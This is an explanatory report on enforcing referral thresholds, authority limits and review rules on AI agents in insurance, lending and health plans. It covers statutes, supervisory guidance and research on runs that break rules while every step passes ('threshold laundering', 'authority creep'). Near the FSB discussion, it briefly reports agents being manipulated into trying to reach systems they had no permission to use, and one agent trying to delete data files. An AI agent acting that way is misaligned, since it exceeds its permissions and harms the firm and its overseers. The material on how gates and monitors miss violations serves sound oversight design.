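# How organisations in regulated sectors enforce referral thresholds, authority limits and review requirements on AI agents

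## The three kinds of rule, and the agents they now apply to

Banks, insurers and health payers let their staff decide cases only within limits. They set these limits through three kinds of rule, which they wrote for people. An authority limit caps the sum a loan officer may lend on her own signature. A referral threshold requires an insurance underwriter, the person who decides whether to accept a risk and at what price, to pass some applications to a senior colleague. A review requirement may require a doctor to look at a file before anyone at a health plan refuses treatment.

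The same firms have started to hand parts of this work to AI agents. An *agent* here is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a sequence of actions through software tools to complete a task. It might read an application, look up a flood map, work out a price and issue the policy. (Insurers also use the word for the people and firms who sell their policies.) Such a task can end in a *consequential decision*, one with a legal, financial or similarly serious effect on a person or firm, such as granting credit, binding insurance or denying treatment. A rule about who may take that decision is easy to state but harder to test on software, because whether an agent kept the rule often depends on the whole case, and most automated checks cover one action at a time.

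### How people delegate decisions

Authority starts with the board of directors, which adopts a statement of risk appetite setting out how much loss the firm will accept and from which kinds of business. Executives translate the statement into underwriting or credit guidelines, then give named people written authority to act within them. A junior property underwriter's letter of authority might let her accept shops and offices with an insured value of up to $2 million, but nothing with a commercial kitchen. Her manager's letter would set a higher limit. Lenders set similar tiers by loan amount and credit grade, usually with a committee at the top.

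Insurers also delegate to outside firms, and some of the documents are public. At Lloyd's, the London insurance market, a syndicate can let a firm called a coverholder accept risks on its behalf. The Lloyd's template *Letter of Authority* identifies the agreement, its period and the class of business, then lists the coverholder's powers to quote and bind risks (put the insurance in force), issue certificates, collect premiums and handle claims. It states that nothing in the letter takes precedence over the binding authority agreement, which contains the actual limits. Munich Re's page *delegated business* describes the arrangement from the insurer's side, including a portal for underwriting guidelines and real-time data.

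A delegate may always act differently from how the principal wanted. *AI In Financial Services* (The Legal 500, 2026) summarises a November 2026 speech on AI by Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. According to the summary, Hall accepted that agents may bring a "new age of delegation" but said that neither delegation nor the misalignment that comes with it is new. The older controls are therefore a sensible place to start.

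A *referral threshold* is a rule that sends a case to a more senior or specialised person once the case reaches a stated quantity or meets a stated condition. The quantity is a fact about the case, such as past losses, a debt-to-income ratio or the number of open exceptions to the guidelines. Past that point, the person handling the case may no longer decide it, even if the answer seems obvious. A usable threshold also has a deadline. *Referral criteria*, a Lloyd's document for firms that sponsor a would-be coverholder, lists the triggers, gives a contact at Lloyd's, and sets the deadline for referral before the sponsor completes its due diligence and before it submits the application.

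An *authority limit* is the largest amount, or the widest class of decision, that a given person or agent may commit the organisation to. The limit depends on who is deciding, so the same $5 million policy can be outside a junior underwriter's authority but within her manager's. Virtual Underwriter's *15.44 Policy Approval* (2005) gives an example from title insurance, which covers defects in the ownership of property. A human title agent may not issue a policy above the limit in its contract unless the company gives specific written approval before the agent issues the commitment or delivers it to the applicant. The agent also needs prior authority for certain classes of extra-hazardous risk, such as cover against builders' liens during construction.

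A *review requirement* obliges a specified kind of person to examine a case before a decision on it takes effect. Banks call this the four-eyes principle. Testing compliance means checking whether someone with the right standing examined the file, in its current form, before the decision went out. Some review requirements depend on the outcome. In American health insurance, for example, a nurse can typically approve a treatment alone, while a refusal on medical grounds goes to a physician.

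In practice the rules interact. A case that crosses a threshold goes up to a manager, whose own limit may be too low for it, and a second signature may be required either way.

### One account, from submission to policy

Suppose a broker sends an insurer a submission for a furniture maker with a single factory. The package contains an email, a standard application form, an inspection report and some loss runs, which are earlier insurers' records of claims. The insurer has three rules:

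| Rule | Quantity tested | Who may decide | When the test must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer an account whose losses over the last five years exceed $250,000 | The sum of all losses dated inside the five years | An underwriting manager, once the sum is over the line | Before the insurer quotes |
| The agent may not bind an account with a total insured value above $10 million | Replacement cost of buildings, contents and business income at one location | The agent up to the limit; above it, a person with enough authority | At the moment of binding |
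| A referred account needs an underwriter's approval before binding | Whether an authorised underwriter examined and approved the account | That underwriter | After the referral and before binding |

The loss rule and the approval rule follow *Compositional Policy Violations* by Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), which examines how underwriting agents come to break such rules. Its cases are illustrations and don't come from a real insurer's files. The $10 million limit and the definition of insured value follow *Governing the Edge* by Singh and Bhowmick (2026), who built a prototype underwriting system that passes any property account above that limit to a human. The *guarded quantity* of a threshold or limit is the number or count compared with it.

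All the work on this account, from the broker's email to the policy in force, is one *run*, a single execution of a task by an agent or a chain of agents, from the first input to the decision that takes effect. A run consists of *steps*. In the first three, an agent extracts names, addresses and values from the documents, looks up flood and fire data for the factory, and adds up the claims, which total $310,000. The fourth step is a *gate*, which tests a condition and allows, blocks or redirects the run depending on the result. Because $310,000 is more than $250,000, the gate redirects the run to the underwriting manager. An agent prepares a file for her. She reads it, goes back to the inspection report, and approves. The agent then calculates a premium and sends the quote, and the broker accepts. A second gate compares the factory's insured value of $6 million with the agent's limit and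 lets the agent bind the policy. The *trace* is the ordered record of every step, with its inputs, outputs and resulting state.

Binding is the *commit point*, the moment when a decision takes effect outside the system and becomes hard to undo. Once the policy is bound, the insurer owes money if the factory burns down that night. The quote is an earlier, softer commitment because the broker can accept it, so the loss rule must already hold when the quote is issued.

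A gate can be a few lines of ordinary code. One gate in Singh and Bhowmick's prototype sends a submission to pricing if the compliance result is "pass" and to a human if it is "fail". A conflicting result gets one automatic retry before it too goes to a human. The $10 million test uses no language model, although a model extracts the figure from the documents beforehand. The prototype ran on synthetic submissions, with stand-ins for the outside databases. Roy and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, put a gate directly before the commit point. Their agent can only recommend that the insurer bind, decline or refer. Its output format has no field for carrying out a binding action, and the system records a decision as final only after a human underwriter has authorised it.

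A *monitor* also evaluates a policy on a run, either during the run or afterwards, but it changes nothing unless someone connects it to a gate. For example, a monitor might go through last night's traces and flag every account that an agent bound above $10 million, but the cover on those accounts would already be in force.

### Why the rules concern the whole run

Nobody can check any of these rules by reading a single output of the agent.

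An account's loss history rarely comes in one document, as Kurady and colleagues point out. Loss runs, supplementary statements from earlier insurers and notices of closed claims arrive one after another, and the agents process them in that order. The $310,000 in the example is therefore the total as of the third step, but the rule applies to the total for the account that the insurer actually quotes. The two totals match only if nothing relevant arrived between that step and the quote, and if no earlier step dropped a claim or counted one twice. Checking this requires the number's *provenance*, the record of which source documents and transformations it came from.

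The insured value has three components, which may enter the run at different steps, and the broker may well correct the contents figure after the agent has worked out a price. The command that binds the policy might include an account number and a premium but no insured value. The limit also applies only to the agent's own decisions, so a $12 million account does not break the rule if an underwriter with a higher limit made the decision and the agent only issued the paperwork. A test of this rule has to establish whose authority is in use as well as the size of the account.

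The approval rule is the clearest case because it concerns the order of events. A bound policy looks the same whether or not an underwriter approved it, so someone has to check that the trace shows a referral, then an approval by the right kind of person, then the binding. On a strict reading, the test also covers the information the underwriter saw. Kurady and colleagues specify a "substantive" review in their version, and approving a file that had lost the important facts would hardly qualify.

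A *step-level check* is a test that uses only the current step and the state visible at it. Even a test at the last step is a step-level check if it receives only a number that an earlier agent wrote down. A *run-level policy* (Kurady and colleagues write "trace-level") is a rule whose satisfaction depends on the history of a run and not on any single step. Kurady and colleagues argue that the governance tools firms now place around agents are almost entirely step-level. They call the resulting failure, in which every step passes its own check but the run as a whole breaks the governing policy, a *compositional policy violation*.

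### How much agents decide now

The most detailed figures come from Britain. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published their fourth survey of AI in finance, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full survey, which included the detailed questions on agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within twelve months, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy, meaning agents that start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement.

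Authority limits for agents matter in practice, despite the 2% figure. According to DIGIT, 80% of the full respondents used agents for decision support, 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions. (The categories overlap because one firm can run several kinds.) Agents in the second group already act on their own when a preset rule allows it, so much depends on how well the firm wrote and tests that rule. Limits also matter for agents that only advise, because such an agent may add up the losses and write the file on which the underwriter relies.

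Most agents do more routine work, though. Productivity and coding agents were the most common types. Some 16% of the full respondents used agents for automated customer communications, and 34% either did so or planned to. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to in the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), interprets this as reluctance to hand over high-impact decisions, which seems right. It also notes that firms reported stronger controls before deployment than after it. DIGIT reports that 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews. These findings are self-reported, and The Legal 500 cautions that they describe the participants and not the whole sector.

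Other surveys point to far more autonomy. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, reported in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That comes to about 58% of all the firms, against 2% in the British survey, probably because the surveys use the word "autonomy" differently. Counting agents that act within preset rules raises the British figure to at least 46%, which closes most of the gap. *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), from the consultancy EY, found that 41% of organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions. However, its 1,754 respondents were business and government leaders in general, so the figure is weak evidence about banks or insurers.

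The insurer AIG has described an early rollout that it built with Anthropic and Palantir. Kurady and colleagues cite AIG's own report that the time to review business fell by a factor of more than five and data accuracy rose from 75% to over 90%. Neither figure measures whether the accounts that needed a referral got one. Allianz and The Baldwin Group have announced comparable deployments in underwriting, and Kurady and colleagues describe pipelines of this kind as keeping humans at designated approval or review steps. The limits are stricter in trading. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

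The FCA holds the firm and its senior managers responsible however autonomous an AI agent is, as The Paypers reported in *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. Its data chief, Jessica Rusu, told Reuters in *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) that the new risk comes mainly from "the ability for something to be done at pace". Speed also makes it impractical for a person to approve every action. Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial institutions and their 78 local affiliates in mid-2026 and found that 30% of respondents were using agents and 25% were piloting them. It wants controls in proportion to a system's permissions and potential impact, without human approval of each output or action, according to HK01 in *代理型AI席捲金融業*. A firm that takes this approach must decide in advance which cases a person has to see and make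 sure those cases reach someone.

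## What regulators and statutes require

The insurer in the furniture maker's case chose the $250,000 and $10 million figures itself, and it can change them because no statute sets them. In a few areas, legislation specifies what kind of person must make a decision. Elsewhere, regulators mostly expect a firm to set its own limits, and they hold its managers responsible when those limits are missing or fail. Some of these duties are legally binding, but much of what regulators have written about AI agents is guidance, which a firm can depart from without breaking the law.

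### Refusals of care

The strictest rules concern health insurance. American health plans may check whether a treatment is medically necessary before paying for it. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health plans and insurers that use AI, an algorithm or other software for these checks. The software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may determine medical necessity. They must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

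The duty applies to each decision about care, including decisions to modify or delay it. An agent that cuts ten physiotherapy sessions to six has modified care. An agent that keeps sending a request back for one more document has arguably delayed care, although no single message would look like a breach. Whether the duty covers automatic approvals is less clear. Approving a request does not deny, delay or modify care, but the sentence that reserves determinations of medical necessity for clinicians has no exception for approvals.

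Other states have followed with different wording. Since September 2025, Texas has barred firms that review treatment requests from using an automated system to make an adverse determination, wholly or partly. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to individually review each denial made on medical grounds. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, which would include an agent.

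State laws of this kind generally don't apply to employers that pay for their workers' care themselves, or to Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover older and disabled Americans in place of the public programme. Medicare Advantage has its own federal regulation. If a plan expects to refuse all or part of a request on medical grounds, a physician or other suitable professional with expertise appropriate to the service must review the case before the plan issues its decision. If the patient asks the plan to reconsider, someone who took no part in the original decision must do so.

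This regulation applies to AI agents, although it does not mention AI. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, explained in February 2024 that a plan may use an algorithm to assist with a decision but must base the decision on the individual patient. For example, a plan cannot end someone's nursing care solely because of a predicted length of stay. CMS later proposed provisions specific to AI but left them out of the rule it finalised in April 2025, so the general provisions still apply.

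### Decisions without a person

European data protection law applies more widely but is less strict. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A bank can therefore refuse a loan automatically and involve a person only if the applicant objects, whereas a Californian health plan must involve a clinician before it refuses care.

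Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European data protection authorities have said in guidance that a reviewer's token signature does not exempt a decision. Under that guidance, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result and should consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, which had given a bank a poor score for a woman who was then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice also reasoned that treating the score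 as mere preparation would leave a gap in protection, because the agency would escape Article 22 and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

The ruling concerned two separate companies, so it is less clear how it applies to a chain of agents inside one bank. Suppose an agent writes a risk rating and a loan officer signs off on whatever the rating suggests. The bank could say that a person decided, but a court could treat the rating as the decision, or find that the officer's signature added nothing. The answer depends on how much the officer relies on the rating. That can't be judged from one file, so the bank would need figures from many cases on how often its officers depart from the rating.

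Britain replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new provisions have applied since February 2026. A firm may now take most significant decisions by automated means alone, as long as it tells the person about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records, so the change helps lenders more than health insurers. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in taking it. When a firm judges whether involvement was meaningful, it must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics.

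Both versions protect individuals, not companies. If the furniture maker is a limited company, neither gives it a right to have a person look at its application.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies its requirements to systems rather than individual decisions. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and assessing risk or setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The list does not include commercial property insurance or lending to companies. A system that only does preparatory work can be exempt from the high-risk category unless it profiles people, as most assessments of a borrower do.

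Article 14 covers the provider, the firm that develops a high-risk system or has it developed under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 covers the deployer, the firm that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system in operation and keep the system's logs for at least six months. A bank that builds a lending agent for itself would have both sets of duties.

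These articles require that someone be able to step in, but they don't require anyone to approve individual loans. The Act's one four-eyes rule covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The drafters included no such rule for credit or insurance.

The high-risk duties do not yet apply. In June 2026 the Council of the EU gave final approval to delaying them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. These dates come from *Response to Consultation*, which the software vendor GOLDAi submitted to an international consultation on AI in finance.

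### What financial supervisors expect

A financial institution can also meet the monitoring duty in Article 26 of the AI Act by following the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. For lending, the European Banking Authority's guidelines on loan origination and monitoring, which have applied since June 2021, give the detail. Under them, a bank should set out the powers and limits of everyone who takes credit decisions, and of any automated model it uses to take them. When it delegates these decisions, it should consider the size and complexity of the loan and the type of borrower. For automated models, it should also have overrides, escalation procedures and quantitative limits.

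These guidelines come close to requiring a letter of authority for a machine. They cover all of a bank's arrangements for deciding on credit, for both business and consumer loans. They are weaker than a statute. Banks and national supervisors must make every effort to comply, but a supervisor that does not intend to comply only has to give its reasons.

Britain relies more on personal accountability. If a firm breaks a regulatory requirement, the FCA can take action against the senior manager responsible for that part of the business, unless she took the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position to prevent it. This statutory duty covers everything in her area, including processes that run without employee involvement.

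The FCA published examples of good and poor practice with AI on 19 October 2026. It proposed no new rules, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026). The good examples include clear escalation routes, continuing monitoring and human oversight that is more than a formality. The FCA also found firms that had deployed AI tools before settling who was responsible for them. Staff had no clear route for escalating problems, and adding governance later left gaps in accountability. In a firm like that, an agent could correctly stop a case at the referral threshold but have no clear route for escalating it.

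For now, American bank supervisors have relaxed their guidance on models and left AI agents out of it. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve guidance that had been the standard reference since 2011 on how banks should test and control their statistical models, as Malka Sprung, the founder of GOLDAi, describes in a working paper attached to the company's submission. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank won't face supervisory criticism solely for not following it, although the agencies can still act if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them novel and rapidly evolving.

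The definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rules. If a lending agent combines a language model, a statistical credit score and a few lines of code that compare the loan with a limit, only the credit score clearly falls under the new guidance. Under the same footnote, the bank has to govern the language model and the limit check through its general risk management, like anything else out of scope. Sprung argues, sensibly, that banks should classify each component by its function, so that calling the whole system an agent does not exempt the score inside it. The agencies have said they will ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including agents. Meanwhile, banks can consult an industry-led framework with 230 control objectives that the US Treasury released in February 2026, but it has no legal force either.

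The most specific text on agents comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities but has no power to bind anyone. Its June 2026 draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, contains 12 practices, the tenth of which concerns human oversight. The draft suggests that firms define which actions an agent may never take and which require human approval at a checkpoint. For payments above a certain value, it mentions approval by one person or by two. Firms might also block agents from accessing payment systems directly, so that a person has to carry out the transaction.

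In the draft, the FSB says firms assessing an agent should consider whether its actions along the way were appropriate, as well as whether it reached its goal. It also says firms should document key intermediate steps, including the tools the agent used and its reasoning for each decision it made by itself. However, the FSB acknowledges that assessing agents in this way is still "a live area of research".

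The draft was less settled on how closely people should supervise AI. It said a person might approve every decision in cases such as health insurance claims. For highly autonomous systems such as agents, it pointed to "human-in-command", where people set the boundaries but do not approve individual decisions. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* explains that this is because reviewing each decision does not scale. An agent that handles health insurance claims fits both descriptions.

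The final version of 15 October 2026 leans towards closer control. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, the FSB now describes more intensive human oversight as critical in higher-risk uses and says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. Such a trigger is in effect a referral threshold, though the firm still chooses what to measure and where to set the limit. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports an FSB case study that helps explain the concern. During testing at a large life insurer, people could manipulate agents into trying to reach systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

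The FSB also dropped the draft's idea that firms should adapt their human resources controls to agents and treat them as "synthetic employees". In the final text, it instead warns that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. It adds that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts, as quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). An underwriter who earned a $2 million limit in January will probably still deserve it in June, but an agent that has gained new tools may behave quite differently under the same limit. The firm would need to test the agent again before renewing its authority.

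All 12 practices are voluntary, and firms can adapt them to their size and risks. But the law firm Skadden expected the draft to influence how national supervisors work, because it brings together what several major regulators already expect (*The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026).

### How much to prescribe

The FSB left most of the detail to firms. In its draft, it offers practices they can choose from and says it does not intend to set an international standard or prescribe one approach to AI. The FSB's *Summary of document history* (2026) lists respondents to the draft ranging from the American Bankers Association to small AI companies and private individuals.

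There is a reasonable case for leaving the detail to firms. The "synthetic employees" idea lasted four months, and a bank that had rebuilt its controls around it would have wasted the effort. Suitable triggers also differ between agents, for example one that blocks stolen cards and one that approves mortgages. But "appropriate" oversight is hard to test, and a firm that wrote its own vague standard can nearly always claim that it complied.

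Some respondents wanted firms to state an agent's authority explicitly and to be able to prove afterwards that the agent stayed within it. GOLDAi argued this most fully. In Sprung's design, a language model may read documents, make plans and propose actions, but it never has the authority to carry them out. A separate layer identifies who is requesting the action and under whose delegated authority, checks the policies and the facts, and then allows the action, forbids it, attaches conditions or sends it to a person. The bank's systems carry out only what this layer has authorised. Each authorisation leaves a record of the facts and the policy version in force, so an outsider can replay the decision.

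Ramasamy, an individual respondent, likewise wanted firms to reconstruct what a group of agents did from evidence independent of the agents' own reports, and to trace a decision through every component that contributed to it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which certifies and insures AI agents, proposed an evidence package for high-risk uses, covering an agent's permissions, how authority passes between agents, and the points where a person must give approval.

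Some of these respondents have commercial interests. Sprung discloses one, along with a pending patent application, and the working paper reports only that a prototype met its own requirements, without comparing it to other designs. The design also has a weakness, which Sprung partly concedes. The separate layer bases its decisions on facts that a language model may have extracted. If the model missed a claim and reported losses of $210,000 instead of $310,000, the layer would allow the quote, and a replay would reproduce the mistake. Sprung responds that firms must validate such inputs and record where they came from, but most of the difficulty lies in doing that.

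Sprung and the health legislators also disagree about where people are useful. Sprung would have people write the rules and handle referrals, because they cannot keep up with an agent's output in real time. California and CMS want a clinician to look at every refusal. Reviewing every refusal is more practical than reviewing every action an agent takes, and a wrongly refused patient may suffer irreversible harm.

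A regulation can combine principles with prescription. The Medicare Advantage regulation sets fairly detailed rules on who must review a refusal and when, but leaves the choice of technology entirely to the plan. Sprung also calls for rules that define outcomes and allow any method. The harder disagreement is over whether a firm must only have sensible limits or must also be able to show that its agents kept to them in a particular case.

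### What they leave open about a run

None of these instruments specifies how to test a rule against the full history of an agent's run, and each leaves a different part of the problem to the firm.

| Instrument | Legal force | What the duty attaches to | What it leaves open about a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1120 | Binding | Each denial, delay or change of care | How to show that the clinician saw the complete record |
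| Medicare Advantage regulation | Binding | Each refusal that the plan expects to issue | Whether a review lapses when new records arrive |
| GDPR Article 22 and its UK replacement | Binding | Each significant decision about an individual | How far earlier automated steps may shape a person's decision |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding, but not yet in application | The high-risk system and its oversight | Which cases a person must see |
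| UK senior-manager duty | Binding | A manager's area of responsibility | Which checks on an agent's runs count as reasonable steps |
| European Banking Authority guidelines | Every effort to comply | The bank's arrangements for credit decisions | Whether to test a limit again when the terms of a loan change |
| US model-risk guidance of 2026 | Guidance | Statistical models | Agents altogether |
| FSB sound practices | Voluntary | Each use of AI, from design to retirement | Whether a value trigger counts one transaction or the run's total |

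A Medicare Advantage plan can have a physician review a request before it issues a refusal, as the regulation requires, and still refuse care without the physician seeing all the evidence. For example, a physician reviews a request for rehabilitation on Monday and agrees that the plan should refuse it. On Tuesday the hospital sends new test results, and an AI agent files them. On Wednesday another agent sends the refusal, although the physician never saw the results, which might have changed her mind. A careful plan would start a fresh review whenever new clinical evidence arrives, but the regulation does not spell that out. A check on Wednesday that reads only a field marked "physician review complete" would let the refusal go out.

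Firms also have to decide for themselves how to calculate the figures they check against a threshold, including when the furniture maker's five-year loss total is final enough to compare with $250,000. A regulator could specify this instead. American anti-money-laundering rules, for instance, require a bank to add up a customer's cash deposits over a business day before comparing the total with the reporting threshold.

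## How a run can break a rule although every step passes

In the rehabilitation case, each step was fine on its own, but the plan still refused care without a physician seeing all the evidence. This is a compositional policy violation, which Kurady and colleagues define by three conditions: the firm checks each step against a policy that covers only that step, each step does its job correctly under that policy, and the sequence still breaks a policy that applies to the whole workflow.

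This definition excludes ordinary mistakes. If an agent reads a $75,000 claim as $7,500 and the account falls below a referral threshold as a result, that is an extraction error, which a better extraction check would catch. Kurady and colleagues also exclude race conditions, where simultaneous processes interfere with each other's data, and steps that use expired data. Their term covers workflows that run one step at a time with every local check in place.

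### A total that grows after the check

The furniture maker's insurer requires a referral before quoting if losses over five years exceed $250,000. In an example from Kurady and colleagues, an agent correctly reads $210,000 of losses from an account's loss run. The referral gate compares this with $250,000 and sends the account down the automatic quoting path. Then a second document arrives with a closed claim of $75,000, dated inside the five years. Another agent reads it correctly and adds it to the account. The total is now $285,000, and the insurer sends a quote without referring the account to the underwriting manager.

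Kurady and colleagues call this *threshold laundering*. Nobody in the example is trying to avoid a referral, although the name suggests intent. The referral is missed because the gate that applies the rule runs before the total is final, and the agent that reads the late claim and produces the final total has no referral rule. The insurer could test both components thoroughly and find nothing wrong with either.

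### Why a more accurate check does not help

Suppose the insurer replaces the gate with one that applies the threshold without error. Two accounts reach it, each with losses of $210,000. One will receive a further claim and the other won't, but the gate's input is the same for both, so it treats them the same way. Changing the threshold would only replace missed referrals with unnecessary ones, or the reverse. Lowering it to $200,000, for example, would refer both accounts, which would catch the late claim but also send the manager an account that didn't need her review.

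*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) states the general result using a standard statistical theorem about the best possible test. For any information available before an action, and any tolerated rate of missed violations, there is a minimum rate at which a gate must block harmless actions. No rule or combination of rules using the same information can do better. More information sometimes lowers the minimum. The result covers a single decision and assumes that the gate does not affect the information it receives. That assumption can fail in practice, because an agent may try something else after a block, but the problem of the two identical inputs remains.

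*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that separates a lack of information from a lack of ability. It uses a hypothetical scheduling assistant that may share when its user is free, but whose offers may not depend on why the user is busy at other times. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same busy slot is a confidential interview and the assistant offers slot 11. Each offer looks acceptable on its own, but comparing the two shows that the offer depended on why the user was busy.

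Pandey and colleagues had nine language models judge variants of this case one action at a time, with 30 trials per model. Eight models never blocked an action. Kimi-K2.6 did so in three trials, but it also blocked a harmless control once. When shown both runs together, eight of the nine models flagged the problem in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17. This rule is harder to test than a referral threshold because even the complete history of one run doesn't reveal the breach.

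### Exceptions that disappear one at a time

A gate can also run at the right moment but use a number that earlier components have changed. Kurady and colleagues call this *authority creep*. In their example, an insurer must escalate any account with three or more material exceptions to its guidelines. An extraction agent flags four possible exceptions on a submission: an expired certificate, conflicting information about whether two locations share an address, an unclassified past loss, and a discrepancy in the floor area.

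The agent's output then passes through several data-cleaning components. One standardises addresses and identifies the two locations as the same property, which leaves three exceptions. Another matches the past loss to a claim already on file and removes it as a duplicate, which leaves two. A third marks the floor area discrepancy as immaterial because it is within a 5% tolerance, which leaves only the expired certificate. The router, a gate that determines who handles the case, compares one exception with the threshold of three and does not escalate.

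Firms let these components merge, classify or remove items for sensible reasons, such as sparing reviewers false alarms. None of the components had the authority to decide who should review the account, but together they determined this before the router ran.

It is also hard to say which component caused the failure. Any one removal still leaves three exceptions, which is enough for escalation. The second removal takes the count below the threshold, so the component responsible depends on the order in which they run:

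| Order of the components | Exceptions left after each | Component that takes the count below three |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses, duplicates, materiality | 3, 2, 1 | Duplicates |
| Duplicates, materiality, addresses | 3, 2, 1 | Materiality |
| Materiality, addresses, duplicates | 3, 2, 1 | Addresses |

Every row has the same evidence and result. An investigator looking for the step that broke the rule would blame a different component in each row, only because the scheduling differs.

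Kurady and colleagues limit authority creep to judgement calls, where a component chooses between reasonable interpretations and its choice removes an exception. Correcting an error, such as deleting a database row that a retry had duplicated, doesn't count. This is a problem for their own example, because merging two records of one property and removing a claim already on file both look like corrections with one right answer. If both were correct, the account had at most two real exceptions and didn't need escalation. The example shows authority creep only if at least two of the three removals were debatable, perhaps because the addresses or claim details matched only roughly.

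Another difficulty is that the rule counts material exceptions, so someone has to decide which ones are material. If the insurer deliberately gave that job to the materiality component, the insurer could argue that the component applied the rule. Whether the run broke the rule therefore depends on who is entitled to classify exceptions, and a guideline written for human underwriters may well not specify this.

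### Where to make the repair

According to Kurady and colleagues, the right repair depends on whether the guarded quantity changes before or after the gate. In threshold laundering, it changes after the gate, so the insurer should run the same test again on the total before committing to it. In authority creep, the count changes before the gate. Moving the gate would not help, because the router already runs after the clean-up. The router instead needs information about all four original exceptions, including why three were removed.

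They also describe two other types of violation. In a *cumulative sum violation*, individually acceptable actions together exceed a limit that no gate checks, so the firm has to add a gate that checks the total. In *context collapse*, successive summaries drop facts that would have changed the decision, so the firm has to go back to the original submission.

Mortgage lenders have long had rules for rerunning a test. Fannie Mae, which buys home loans from American lenders, operates an automated underwriting system called Desktop Underwriter (DU). Fannie Mae's *Accuracy of DU Data, DU Tolerances, and Errors in the Credit Report* (2019) requires the final loan to match the lender's last submission to DU or stay within set tolerances. Otherwise, the lender must resubmit the case. For example, the lender must resubmit if the borrower's debt-to-income ratio rises from 44% to 46%, but not if it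 rises from 46% to 48%. Under Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide*, the lender may also have to underwrite the loan again if debts come to light after the underwriting decision but before closing, a situation very similar to the insurer's late $75,000 claim.

A firm still has to decide which changes should trigger a new test. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared several answers using sixteen database operations, such as restarting a job or granting someone access. In scripted trials, they changed the stored data just before an operation took effect. Some changes made the operation unsafe and others were harmless. A guard that blocked after any change anywhere stopped every harmless case, and one that blocked after any change to the relevant record stopped 80% of them. A guard that rechecked the actual safety conditions stopped no harmless cases and blocked every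 unsafe operation that those conditions covered, but it missed all five extra hazards that they did not cover.

The insurer should therefore add up the losses again when a new claim arrives, but it doesn't need to restart the account because the broker corrected a telephone number. It also has to write down every condition that matters, since the guard won't test any that the insurer leaves out.

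Authority creep is harder to repair. The workflow has to keep a record of the exceptions it removes, and a person or a model has to judge whether each removal was justified. Kurady and colleagues warn that a language model doing this may reason like the component that removed the exception and reach the same conclusion. The insurer could instead have the router count every exception that a component removed by judgement, but more accounts would then go to people.

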